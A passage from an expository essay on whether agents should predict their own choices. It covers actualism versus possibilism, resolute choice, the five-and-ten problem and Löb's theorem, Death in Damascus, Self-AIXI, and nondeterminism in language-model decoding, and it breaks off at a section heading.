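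Stella can give two injections, but no intention she can form now would lead her to give both. Actualists think her obligations depend on what she would do later, so she shouldn't give the first. Many of them add that an obligatory course of action must be securable, meaning that the agent could now form an intention that would lead her to complete it. Giving both injections isn't securable for Stella. Possibilists think she ought to do the best she can over her whole life, whatever she would in fact do, so she should give the first injection.

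Both views have awkward consequences. Possibilists tell Stella to do something that is bound to lead to the worst outcome. Actualists excuse her from curing Bob just because she is disposed to act wrongly.

Cohen and Timmerman vary the stakes to show that each view gets something right. If the first injection alone would kill Bob, which is worth −10,000, it seems wrong to start. But suppose his illness will also kill him tomorrow if he gets neither injection, so that giving neither is worth −9,999. Then it seems wrong not to try. Neither actualism nor possibilism gives both answers.

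Their own view, which they call probabilism, denies that there is any truth about what Stella would freely do later. There is only a chance p, between 0 and 1, that she would follow through. They find the value of starting by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results:

value of starting = 10p + (−10)(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Not starting is worth 0, so she ought to start only if p is greater than 0.5. At exactly 0.5, she has no obligation either way, because under their rule an act is obligatory only if it has a higher expected value than every alternative.

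In their versions of the three cases, Stella has a 10% chance of following through. The last column shows the chance she would need, by the same formula, for it to be right to start.

| Case | Both | First only | Neither | Value of starting if p = 0.1 | Should she start? | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First injection alone harms Bob | +10 | −10 | 0 | −8 | No | 0.5 |
| First injection alone kills him | +10 | −10,000 | 0 | −8,999 | No | about 0.999 |
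| He will also die without treatment | +10 | −10,000 | −9,999 | −8,999 | Yes | about 0.0001 |

Cohen and Timmerman also consider versions in which Stella can't give the second injection. In these versions, actualists, possibilists and probabilists all agree that she shouldn't start, since nobody is obliged to do what they can't do.

Probabilism applies to one decision at a time. Once Stella has given the first injection, she ought to give the second, however unlikely she was to do so. When Cohen and Timmerman calculate whether she should give the first injection, they also leave out the probability that she will. Spohn and Levi would agree that it should be left out.

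### Does the calculation need an open future?

Cohen and Timmerman argue that there can be no truth beforehand about what someone will freely choose. Their argument closely resembles the fatalist's, but starts from the present instead of the past. If it is part of how things are now that Stella will freely give the first injection, she can't do anything about it, and so she isn't free. They conclude that freedom is incompatible with both eternalism and determinism. An Ockhamist can reply, as they would to the fatalist, that this truth is only a soft fact.

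The calculation doesn't depend on this argument. An Ockhamist may think it already true or false that Stella would follow through, admit that nobody can know which, and advise her not to start because the chance is only 10%. White attributes a rule of this kind to Frank Jackson: an agent should do whatever has the greatest expected value given her evidence. The views differ if Stella has a 10% chance of following through but in fact would. An actualist then has to say that she ought to start, even though the low chance gave her good reason not to. Cohen and Timmerman say that there is no such truth about what she would do.

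Probabilism also seems open to the main objection to actualism, that it lets agents escape obligations through their own faults. Cohen and Timmerman answer this objection for the versions in which Stella can't give the second injection. But if she has a 10% chance of giving it freely, she *can* give it, and their rule still excuses her from starting because she probably won't give the second injection, even if she is to blame for being unreliable.

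Cohen and Timmerman mention a possible remedy in a footnote. On a hybrid view, "ought" has two senses, one that follows the actualist's judgments and one that follows the possibilist's. They think this is the most plausible view for anyone who accepts that there are truths about what people would freely do, and that an open-future theorist could adopt a version of it. We could then advise Stella not to start and still criticize her for not curing Bob.

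### Coping with a weakness or taking advantage of it

White asks the same question for an agent who knows her own faults. Ideally, you would phone your mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her. But you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel if you call. White thinks you may do better to send an email.

Suppose you predict that you will speak cruelly to someone. Berislav Marušić would call this epistemic evasion, because you should be deciding how to speak to them instead of predicting it. White replies that you can predict your cruelty and still accept that you would be responsible for it. You are admitting only that a resolution you make now won't settle what you say later.

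An agent can also use self-prediction as an excuse. Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he reveals it now, when it will impress the popular crowd. He may be right that this is better than revealing it later for no benefit. But White thinks Pierre is just giving in to his weakness, whereas the person who sends the email is trying to limit the harm her own weakness would do.

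The two cases differ in the reasons for choosing the second-best option. The email protects your mother's feelings, which is also a reason to phone her and be kind. Pierre's reason is his popularity, which he would have to give up to be a loyal friend. Under what White calls an anti-opportunism constraint, a person who expects to fail to do the best thing must be able to justify the second-best option without counting any benefit she would have to forgo if she were going to do the best thing.

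This rule can reverse a verdict based on expected value. Suppose Stella has a 55% chance of following through, so starting is worth (20 × 0.55) − 10 = 1. If she gives neither injection, she can leave work early, which is worth 2, so expected value favors leaving early. White wouldn't let her count the 2, because curing Bob would outweigh it if she could rely on herself. Starting is then worth 1 and not starting 0, so she should start. If her chance of following through were only 10%, she could still decline to protect Bob from harm, because that reason doesn't compete with curing him.

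White also gives an example in which it may be right to start something one will probably abandon. Green has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. He expects that if he goes in to confess, he will leave without saying anything. Confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway.

Patty's case is harder. She is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes, because she will probably relapse and a new pack would cost her $10. White's rule allows her to keep it, since saving money is compatible with quitting. But keeping the pack makes a relapse more likely. White is inclined to think she should put improving her chances of quitting ahead of saving money if she fails. He isn't sure this needs a separate rule, because the benefits of quitting are so large that even a small improvement in her chances could be worth more than $10.

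### Sophisticated and resolute choice

If Patty threw the pack away, she would be influencing her later choice as well as predicting it. Decision theorists distinguish two ways of planning for a time when an agent will want something different. A sophisticated chooser works backward. She predicts what she will choose at the last step, uses this to predict her choice at the step before it, and rejects any plan she wouldn't carry out. A resolute chooser, in the philosopher Edward McClennen's sense, adopts the plan that is best overall and later sticks to it because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise prefer to stop.

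Suppose Stella knows that after the first injection Bob will beg her to stop and she will want to. If she is sophisticated, she predicts that she will stop, so starting is worth −10 and she gives neither injection. If she could arrange for a colleague to give the second one, and doing so would lower her payoff by 1, she would do that and end up with 9. If she is resolute, she gives both injections and ends up with 10.

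Resolute choice looks better here, but its critics say that having made a plan in the morning gives Stella no reason to go on once she would rather stop. Defenders answer that people who can rely on their own plans do better by their own standards and don't have to pay for restraints.

A possibilist thinks that Stella should start even if she is going to stop halfway, whereas a resolute chooser starts because she expects that, having made the plan, she won't stop. That prediction may be wrong. If making a firm resolution raises Stella's chance of following through from 0.1 to 0.9, starting is worth (20 × 0.9) − 10 = 8. If the resolution raises her chance only to 0.3, starting is worth −4, and she shouldn't start. Like the note-reading courier, she has to allow for how what she thinks now will affect what she does later.

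### Programs that simulate their own choices

*Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents* (Hübner, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that predicts its own choices by running a copy of itself. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) program has goals, intentions it has committed to, and beliefs about its surroundings. Its developer gives it a library of plans for reaching the goals. A step in one of these plans is a conditional instruction, such as "if the cell to the south is free, move south". The program's intention to reach its destination is a commitment, and running the copy gives it a prediction of its choices.

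The program had to cross a grid. Its usual rule was to move to whichever free neighboring cell was nearest its destination. When it reached a wall, this rule made it step right, then back left, over and over forever.

In the first experiments, only the program's own actions changed the grid, and the program had a perfect model of their effects. Starting from the program's present position, the simulation takes the program's preferred action, works out the result, and repeats. It stops when it reaches the goal or finds a problem, such as a missed deadline or a return to a cell it has already visited. Because the simulation always takes the preferred action, it has only one history to follow. Hübner and colleagues say that they can therefore "compute the future instead of possible futures". The amount of calculation grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas in ordinary planning, which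 considers many actions at each step, it usually grows exponentially.

If the simulation finds a problem, the simplest version of the program doesn't set out. An actualist would approve, since the program could reach the destination by another route but wouldn't take it. A more advanced version searches its less preferred actions for a detour to somewhere its usual rule will work again. It then adds the detour to its library as the preferred plan. The program is resolute in a way people can't easily copy, because it rewrites the instructions it will follow later.

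The advanced version reached its destination on all three grids. On a grid with one straight wall, it took 15 moves and examined 8,414 states when it left its usual path as early as possible. When it left as late as possible, it took 19 moves but examined only 2,578 states.

When the simulation shows that the program would get stuck in a loop, the program changes course and avoids it. The simulation still correctly predicted what the program would have done without looking ahead. If the simulation finds no problem, the program carries on as before and the prediction comes true. The simulated copy can't run simulations of its own, which prevents an endless series of copies within copies but also means that it doesn't behave exactly like the original.

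In later experiments, walls appeared and disappeared at random. The simulation followed only the most likely result of each action, multiplied the probabilities as it went, and stopped when the product fell below a set level. When that level was 0.9 and the walls changed about once every ten moves, the program crossed the grid in time in only 30% of its attempts, because it spent too long searching. When the walls changed more often than every second move, the probabilities were rarely high enough for it to search. It moved at random when its usual rule would have failed, and crossed in time more often. Hübner and colleagues suggest that a program should require more certainty before planning ahead when its surroundings change quickly, though they tested this in only one kind of grid.

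The probability of one history can be a poor guide to the chance of success. If each of seven moves has a 90% chance of producing its most likely result, all seven do so with a probability of about 48%. But the program may also reach its goal in many of the other histories. Cohen and Timmerman's formula would include those too, because it adds up the outcomes.

### What would settle the dispute

Evidence about planning can't show whether predictions of free choices are already true. An Ockhamist and an open-future theorist who agree about the chances can pay the same price for a ticket on the courier and give Stella the same advice. To decide between them, we would need to know whether such choices are undetermined and, if they are, whether a truth about a choice would make it unfree, as fatalists have long argued.

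How far an agent can rely on its later choices is mostly an empirical question. We could compare how often it finishes what it starts when it has resolved to finish and when it hasn't. If the agent is a program, we can run it many times from the same starting state. For people, we have to use rougher evidence, such as the would-be marathon runner's record of keeping her resolutions. An agent should plan as a sophisticated chooser does if its resolutions make little difference, but it can be resolute if they reliably hold.

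Actualists and possibilists could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether Stella acts wrongly by not giving the first injection. They are partly arguing about whether "ought" is for guiding her next step, given her faults, or for judging her against the best she could do. If it has both uses, as the hybrid view allows, she can be right not to give the first injection and still be at fault for being someone who wouldn't give the second.

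## What happens when a decision procedure treats its own action as known

When Stella considers the first injection, she compares giving it with not giving it as though she might do either. A program that can read its own source code may be able to prove which of its options it will take. It then has to judge what would happen if it took an option it knows it won't take, and several standard ways of judging this give absurd answers.

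### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss a program that must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and whose only aim is to end up with as much money as possible. Call its action A and the money it ends up with U. If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 10. The program has the code for this small world and for itself, and it works like this:

1. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
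2. If it finds a proof of such a statement in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5.
3. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the program searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though $10 is more.

The trouble comes from the statement P, "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0." If the program takes the $5, P is true, even though its second half looks false. The program's "if" is the material conditional of elementary logic, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" means only "either A is not 10, or U is 0", which is true whenever A is not 10.

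So if the program proves P first, it takes the $5, which makes P true. The proof contains no mistake. Similarly, the conforming courier went south because it had written "south" in its note, which made the note correct. But the courier could just as well have written "north", and nothing so far shows that a proof of P exists.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. With □P now meaning "P is provable", the theorem is

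□(□P → P) → □P.

This is surprising, because it seems that a reliable system should be able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every statement P. According to the theorem, it can do so only when it can also prove P.

The usual proof relies on a sentence L that refers to itself and says "if L is provable, then P." Suppose the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. It can then reason as follows:

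1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, because that is what L says. It is also provable that L is provable, since the system can check the proof. Together these give a proof of P.
2. So if L is provable, P is provable, and therefore P is true.
3. "If L is provable, then P" is L itself, so the system has now proved L.
4. Since L is provable, P follows by step 2.

To apply the theorem to the program, we only need to show that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Suppose P is provable. The program will find the proof and take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0. Then U = 5, which makes the first half of P true, and A is not 10, which makes the second half true. The system can prove each of these steps from the program's code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. The program finds that proof and takes the $5. Because the program searches for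 only a limited time, a strict version of the argument needs a form of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch published in 2019.

The program can go wrong even if we don't make $10 the default. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that looks for any proof of what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes the action the proof shows to be better. In the simple world it takes the $10, because the proof that works through the world's code is very short. But we can replace that code with code that provably gives the same results and is much harder to analyze. A proof that works through the new code is long, while the spurious proof hardly grows, because it doesn't depend on how the world works. The program therefore finds the spurious proof first and takes the $5.

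### Conditionals about options one won't take

This program's code determines its choice, so "A = 5" is true before the program runs, whichever theory of future contingents is correct, and the program can prove it. But once it can prove that A is not 10, it can prove both "if A = 10 then U = 0" and "if A = 10 then U = 10". Every statement that begins "if A = 10" is true, so these statements can't help it decide whether to take the $10.

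This doesn't mean that material conditionals are always useless for making decisions. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, argues that nothing more complicated is needed, as long as the agent thinks it might take any of the actions available to it. His example is Bob, who wants a hot shower in a foreign hotel. The left tap has no label and the right one says "c", which Bob takes to mean "cold". He therefore believes that if he turns on the left tap he will get hot water, and that if he turns on the right one he will get cold. (He is in Italy, where "c" stands for "caldo", or hot, but his reasoning is sound.)

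If Bob were certain that he would turn on the left tap, his beliefs would rule out every situation in which he turns on the right one. He would then have to accept both "if I turn on the right tap I will get cold water" and "if I turn on the right tap I will get hot water". Bonanno prevents this by assuming that an agent doesn't know what it will do before it chooses, and he defends the assumption with Levi's claim that deliberation crowds out prediction. Bonanno accepts that an agent in his model therefore can't know beforehand that its choice will be rational. The assumption seems reasonable for a person who hasn't decided. But a program with access to its own code may be able to prove what it will do, and assuming that it doesn't know won't stop it from doing so.

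Probabilities have the same problem. To estimate how likely an outcome B is if it takes action A, an agent can use the conditional probability

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If an agent is certain that it won't take action A, the probability of any outcome given A is 0/0, which is undefined. Standard probability theory makes such certainty hard to avoid, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that knows its code and its inputs is therefore certain of its action.

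People can know they will take the $10 without running into this difficulty. Someone who tries to imagine taking the $5 may think "I'd have to be blind", but that strange thought is harmless because she still takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant worry about an agent that takes the $5, knows that it will, and has an equally strange belief about the $10 that keeps it from noticing its mistake.

### Acting against a proof of one's own action

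One repair is to have the program first search for a proof that it won't take a certain option and, if it finds one, take that option immediately.

This rule blocks the proof of P. If A = 10, then U = 10 according to the world's code but U = 0 according to P. U can't be both, so a proof of P leads in a few more steps to a proof that A is not 10. The program would find that proof and take the $10, and the system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, it therefore can't prove P, and the program takes the $10 in the ordinary way. The first search has to be somewhat longer than the second, because the proof that A is not 10 is longer than the proof of P.

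The drawback is that the program can never prove that it will avoid a terrible action. Suppose it could also burn both bills. If it ever found a proof that it wouldn't burn them, it would burn them. This can't happen if its proof system is sound, but Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove even its own consistency. The program therefore has to rely on its proof system being sound without being able to verify it, and if the system has a flaw, the rule may make the program take the worst action available.

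### Adding uncertainty

The program might instead be uncertain about what it will do. It could allow for hardware faults, or be uncertain about a logical fact it hasn't yet worked out, much as a person might give a 10% chance that a distant digit of pi is 7. Each action then has a probability above zero, so the conditional probabilities are defined.

An agent's estimate of what would happen if it took an unlikely action may be badly wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is almost certain it will take the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and in that case it would be insane and would probably do many other harmful things. So it expects going right to turn out badly, and it goes left. The right path may be good, but the agent has estimated what happens when it is broken, not what would happen if it went right while working normally.

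Uncertainty about its situation doesn't help the agent either. If the agent is 95% confident that it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can still reason spuriously about the case where it does.

### Exploring at random

A program that faces similar choices many times can learn from experience by sometimes taking an action at random. If it takes the $5 once in every hundred choices and the $10 otherwise, it loses 5 cents per choice on average, but it sees what happens when it takes each bill. Researchers call this epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter they use for the small probability.

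The program must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it might conclude that taking the $10 yields $10 only on exploratory turns and keep taking the $5 on ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a probabilistic version of acting against a proof, in which the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take.

Exploration can also mislead an agent, because it shows what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. In one of their examples, the agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A random theft might bring in money and go unpunished, since the interviewer couldn't have predicted it and may not think a one-off anomaly worth punishing. But the interviewer would never hire an agent that decided to steal as a matter of course. An agent that learned from its random thefts could therefore wrongly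 conclude that deliberate stealing is profitable too.

### A separate kind of "if"

The remaining repair is to use a different kind of conditional for decisions. To find the value of taking the $10, we could replace the program's action with 10 in the world's code and run the code. The result is U = 10, whatever the program can prove about its actual choice.

This works because we have already marked where the program's action enters the code. Demski and Garrabrant point out that we divide the world into an agent and everything else when we describe the problem from outside, but an agent inside the world has to find that division itself. If the world also contains a copy of the program, or another program that provably gives the same answer, someone has to decide whether replacing one program's action with 10 also replaces the other's.

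Most theories of counterfactuals don't help, because they are based on what happens in possible situations where the condition is true. A deterministic program with fixed code and inputs can't give a different output in any logically possible situation. Demski and Garrabrant therefore treat reasoning about such logical counterfactuals as an open problem.

### Death in Damascus

Evidential and causal decision theory, the two main theories of rational choice, give act credences different roles. An evidential decision theorist chooses the action that she would be most pleased to learn she had taken. She values action a at

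V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s),

where s ranges over the possible states of the world, and u(a, s) is how good the result is. A causal decision theorist considers only what her action can bring about. If the action doesn't affect which state is actual, she values it at

U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s).

Act credences cancel out of V(a), provided none of them is zero. They can affect U(a), because the probability of a state may depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to take each action.

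Allan Gibbard and William Harper illustrated this in 1978 with a story about a man who has an appointment with Death. In one version, a traveler must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city she will choose and is waiting there. His predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever city she chooses. Meeting him lowers her utility by 10, and traveling to Aleppo lowers it by 1 more than traveling to Damascus.

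This is simple for an evidential theorist. If she goes to Damascus, she has a 90% chance of meeting Death, so V(Damascus) = −9. The chance is the same in Aleppo, but going there lowers her utility by 1, so V(Aleppo) = −10 and she goes to Damascus.

A causal theorist first needs to know how likely Death is to be in each city. If her credence that she will go to Damascus is d, the probability that he is there is 0.9d + 0.1(1 − d), or 0.1 + 0.8d. So

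U(Damascus) = −10(0.1 + 0.8d) = −1 − 8d,

U(Aleppo) = −1 − 10(0.9 − 0.8d) = −10 + 8d.

| Credence in Damascus | Probability that Death is in Damascus | U(Damascus) | U(Aleppo) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −1 | −10 | Damascus |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 | −6 | Damascus |
| 0.5625 | 0.55 | −5.5 | −5.5 | Neither |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | −7 | −4 | Aleppo |
| 1 | 0.9 | −9 | −2 | Aleppo |

Under the causal theory, if the traveler is sure that she will go to one of the two cities, Damascus or Aleppo, she should go to the other. Her case is like the contrary courier's, except that the jump is at 0.5625 instead of 0.5.

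On Spohn and Levi's view, she can't have a credence about where she will go. She then can't have one about where Death is either, as with the arrival of the courier's parcel, so the causal calculation can't begin.

### Changing one's mind while deliberating

Brian Skyrms and others have studied what happens if the traveler changes her act credences as she deliberates. She starts with some value of d, sees which city looks better, becomes a little more confident that she will go there, and calculates again. U(Damascus) exceeds U(Aleppo) by 9 − 16d. Suppose she changes d by 1/32 of this difference each time. Starting from 0.5, she moves to 0.531, then 0.547, then 0.555. Each step halves her distance from 0.5625. If she instead changes d by 1/8 of the difference, she moves from 0.5 to 0.625, then back to 0.5, and never settles.

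Even when she settles on 0.5625, the two cities look equally good, so the theory still doesn't determine where she should go. A causal theorist can reply that she should act on her estimates once her deliberation has settled, and that either city is then acceptable. But if she picks Damascus and becomes certain that she will go there, Aleppo looks better again.

Her estimate of −5.5 is also much better than the average result she can expect. If Death is right 90% of the time however people choose, travelers who end up in Damascus 56.25% of the time lose an average of 9 from meeting him and about 0.44 from trips to Aleppo, a total of about 9.44. Evidential theorists, who all go to Damascus, lose an average of 9.

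Causal theorists don't think this decides the matter. Death is already in one city or the other, and nothing the traveler does will move him. If she is about to enter Damascus, she should think there is a 90% chance that Death is there. On that estimate, her expected loss from turning toward Aleppo would be only 2. Evidential theorists answer that turning toward Aleppo would give her strong evidence that Death was waiting there instead.

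### From AIXI to Self-AIXI

The traveler has to predict only one choice. An agent that learns over a long life may also use predictions of its later choices to decide what to do now.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no computer could run. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans the course of action with the highest expected reward. It treats itself as separate from the environment and doesn't need to predict its own actions, because it works out the best ones for the whole future.

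In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI, which replaces most of this planning with self-prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that Self-AIXI has a model of its environment and a separate model of its own behavior. The self-model is a weighted mixture of policies, or rules for choosing actions, that the agent might be following. Self-AIXI estimates the reward it would get from taking each available action and then behaving as its self-model predicts, and it chooses the action with the highest estimate. As the self-model learns from these choices, it can come to predict that the agent will keep making improvements of this kind, and the reward estimates then include those improvements.

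Self-AIXI can therefore use self-prediction without relying on a credence about its current choice. It compares all the actions it could take now and uses the self-model only for what comes later, which Levi would allow. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people arguably do much the same, since they plan without knowing which strategy they will follow.

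Catt and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually behaves like AIXI. One assumption is that the self-model includes the policy Self-AIXI follows, which is hard to guarantee because that policy depends on the self-model. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to meet this condition, as does the 2025 work on grains of truth.

Another assumption concerns the agent's estimates for courses of action it doesn't take. Catt and colleagues conjectured that it holds in all but a few exotic cases, but Meulemans and colleagues disprove this. They construct a computable environment and a measure of simplicity for which an agent like Self-AIXI never learns to act as well as its beliefs would allow, even though its actual policy is among those it considers. So an agent can predict itself correctly and still misjudge the alternatives, as in the five-and-ten problem.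 *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes random exploration as the remedy. With a small chance of exploring at each step, Self-AIXI provably comes within a small margin of the best possible performance in the long run, a result that doesn't rely on the unproved assumptions.

### Predicting actions and observations together

Self-AIXI has separate models of its policy and its environment, and it updates the first only from its actions and the second only from its observations. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two models. Their agents consider whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. After each action or observation, the agent gives more weight to the universes that made it likely.

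An action can then be evidence about the rest of the world. Their main example is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player is running the same program and will make the same choice, and a 20% chance that the other player is tossing a coin. Suppose also that the agent's choice is no evidence about which of these is true.

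If the agent cooperates, the probability that the other player does too is 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.9, so cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it defects, that probability is 0.1, and defecting is worth (0.1 × 3) + (0.9 × 1) = 1.2. An agent that learns from its own actions in this way will cooperate. A causal theorist would treat the other player's choice as fixed, and defecting then yields 1 more whatever that choice is.

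This evidential link arises even if no one tells the agent that it is playing against a copy. The agents give more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe in which two agents share code is shorter to describe than one in which each has its own. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent weights universes this way, its beliefs about its own policy and about its environment are never fully independent.

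### When agents predict one another

An agent that predicts other agents must allow for their predictions of it, which in turn allow for its predictions of them. Meulemans and colleagues show that this needn't prevent accurate prediction. Their main condition, which they call a grain of truth, is met if an agent gives some weight to the universe it is actually in, including itself and the other agents. Its predictions of its own actions and observations then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

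The condition is hard to meet. Suppose agent 1 notices that the possibilities it considers don't include agent 2's policy, and adds it. This changes agent 1's beliefs and may change its best policy to one that agent 2 hasn't considered. If agent 2 then adds that policy, its own best policy may change, and so on. The agents need a fixed point, which is a set of possibilities that already contains the policies they will choose by using that set. Reflective oracles provide one, and the agents eventually come close to an equilibrium in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs.

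These results are about ideal agents that no computer can run. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, so their predictions are consistent partly because they share a source that already contains the answers. Meulemans and colleagues expect that agents built from neural networks would probably not satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, and they don't know how much of the benefit such agents would keep.

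### Why they choose evidential decision theory

Predicting its own actions doesn't by itself commit an agent to evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues describe how a causal theorist could use the same kind of universe model, by having the agent update its beliefs about the universe on its observations but not on the actions it is considering.

They choose the evidential version partly because it allows similar agents to cooperate, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent an intervention from outside. They argue that causal theory suits an agent that acts on a system from outside. The universe produces the agents inside it, so an agent's choice is part of how events unfold and is evidence about them. An agent that ignored this evidence would predict less accurately.

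The point about accuracy holds for prediction. If I learn that I have cooperated, I should become more confident that my copy has too. But a causal theorist can agree and still say that the copy's choice isn't an effect of mine and so gives me no reason to cooperate. The appeal to cooperation won't persuade her either, because the dispute is about whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy.

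The evidential version also has to deal with 0/0. Meulemans and colleagues require the agent to give every possible sequence of actions and observations a nonzero probability, which it can do by including a universe where everything happens at random. The conditional probabilities then always exist, but as with the cosmic ray, they may not be sensible. An agent may believe that departing from its usual behavior would show that it lived in a universe with very low rewards. It never departs, so it never finds out whether it is wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any deterministic environment, there are beliefs of this kind that make the policy look best.

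They present their framework as a way to avoid logical counterfactuals. The agent is uncertain which program it is running, so it doesn't have to imagine its own program giving an output that it can't give. But by their theorem, this uncertainty shrinks as the agent learns. If its policy is deterministic, the probability it assigns to any other action tends toward zero, and its evaluation of the alternatives comes to depend on possibilities it has almost ruled out. The framework therefore avoids the contradiction in the five-and-ten problem, but the agent still has difficulty judging an option it is nearly certain not to take.

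### Should a decision theory use self-predictions?

Predictions of an agent's later choices cause little dispute. Stella needs one to decide about the first injection, and Self-AIXI uses them at every step. People disagree about predictions of the choice an agent is making now.

Running thousands of causal and evidential programs against a predictor that is right 90% of the time wouldn't settle the dispute, because both sides can already calculate that the averages should be close to 9.44 and 9. They disagree about whether to judge a choice by the average outcome for people who make it, or by what it causes given where Death already is.

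Mathematicians could make progress on the five-and-ten problem, but they would need a method for working out what each option would lead to. The method would have to give the right answer even when the agent can prove what it will do, work without random actions, and handle copies of the agent. An agent using it could then know its own choice without harm. If someone proved that no such method exists, designers would in practice have to follow Levi's ban on predicting one's current choice, at least to the extent of keeping agents from being certain what they will choose.

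An agent that relies on predictions of its current choice is also open to manipulation. Demski and Garrabrant note that if an agent will take whichever of two actions someone predicts, a predictor can control it by choosing which prediction to announce. A dispatcher could send the conforming courier down either road by handing it a note predicting that road, and the prediction would be correct in either case. The agent's best protection is to decide beforehand how it will respond to each prediction. We can test a program for this weakness by changing only the prediction it receives about its own choice and checking whether the choice changes.

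## What a learned system's predictions about itself refer to, and how accurate they are

A large language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often writes about what it will do next. Suppose one drives the courier's van and writes at 9:00, "I will take the north road at ten." Its behavior comes from its weights, billions of numbers adjusted in training, rather than from a programmer's rule for choosing roads. Nobody can work out its choice by reading the weights, as one might by reading the fixed-rule courier's code.

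The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and a separate rule picks one and adds it to the text. The courier's statement is true if the model writes the tokens that send the van north at 10:00, so whether it is already true at 9:00 depends on what determines those tokens.

### What fixes the later output

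The weights normally stay the same during a conversation. Together with the text so far, they determine the probabilities for the next token, apart from rounding. The system then either takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding or temperature zero, or draws a token at random, which is called sampling. In sampling, the temperature setting controls how often it draws an unlikely token. The draws usually come from a pseudo-random generator, whose starting number is called the seed.

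Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same input, although in theory it shouldn't. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, which matters when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* where a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On other hardware settings, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote a different word, and everything after it could differ too.

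Researchers ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together). On a set of competition mathematics problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. When the model calculated with 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format, the variation in both vanished on that test.

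This variation has ordinary causes, though it looks random to a user. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the same multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest source of variation is that a server combines each request with whatever other requests have arrived. The road the van takes could therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at 10:00.

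Such changes are rare. *MarginGate* (2026) found that they occur mostly when the model's top options are almost equally likely, and made one model's output exactly repeatable by rechecking about 19% of its steps. If the model gives the north road a 99% probability, rounding is very unlikely to change that step, though it might change an earlier word that the choice depends on.

The model may also receive traffic reports or new instructions before 10:00. Its weights determine how it would respond to each possible message, but not which message will arrive.

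| Set-up after the 9:00 statement | What is settled at 9:00 | Status of "I will take the north road" |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding or a stored seed, repeatable arithmetic, no new input | The output | Already true or false |
| The same, on a shared server with varying batches | The output, unless a near-tie occurs | Already true or false if no near-tie matters, or if the other requests are settled |
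| Sampling from a physically random source, no new input | The probability of each output | A future contingent, if both roads have some chance |
| New input from people or tools | The response to each possible input | A future contingent if the input is still open and affects the choice |

In the third row, the chance of going north is already settled, although the choice of road is not. That chance is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would end with the van going north. Suppose the model will first write either "traffic is light" (probability 0.6) or "traffic is heavy" (probability 0.4), and that it goes north with probability 0.9 after the first and 0.4 after the second. Its overall chance of going north is (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.7.

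The model never has to calculate this 0.7. It calculates 0.6 and 0.4 at one step, and 0.9 or 0.4 at a later one. So its weights can determine how likely it is to do something even if it has no direct way to report that probability.

The 9:00 statement also becomes part of the text the model reads when it chooses. A model that would have gone north 70% of the time might go north 95% of the time after writing that it will, so it has a response function, like the note-reading courier. The statement can't have this effect if the software deletes it before the model reads it again.

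### A choice that nobody has recorded

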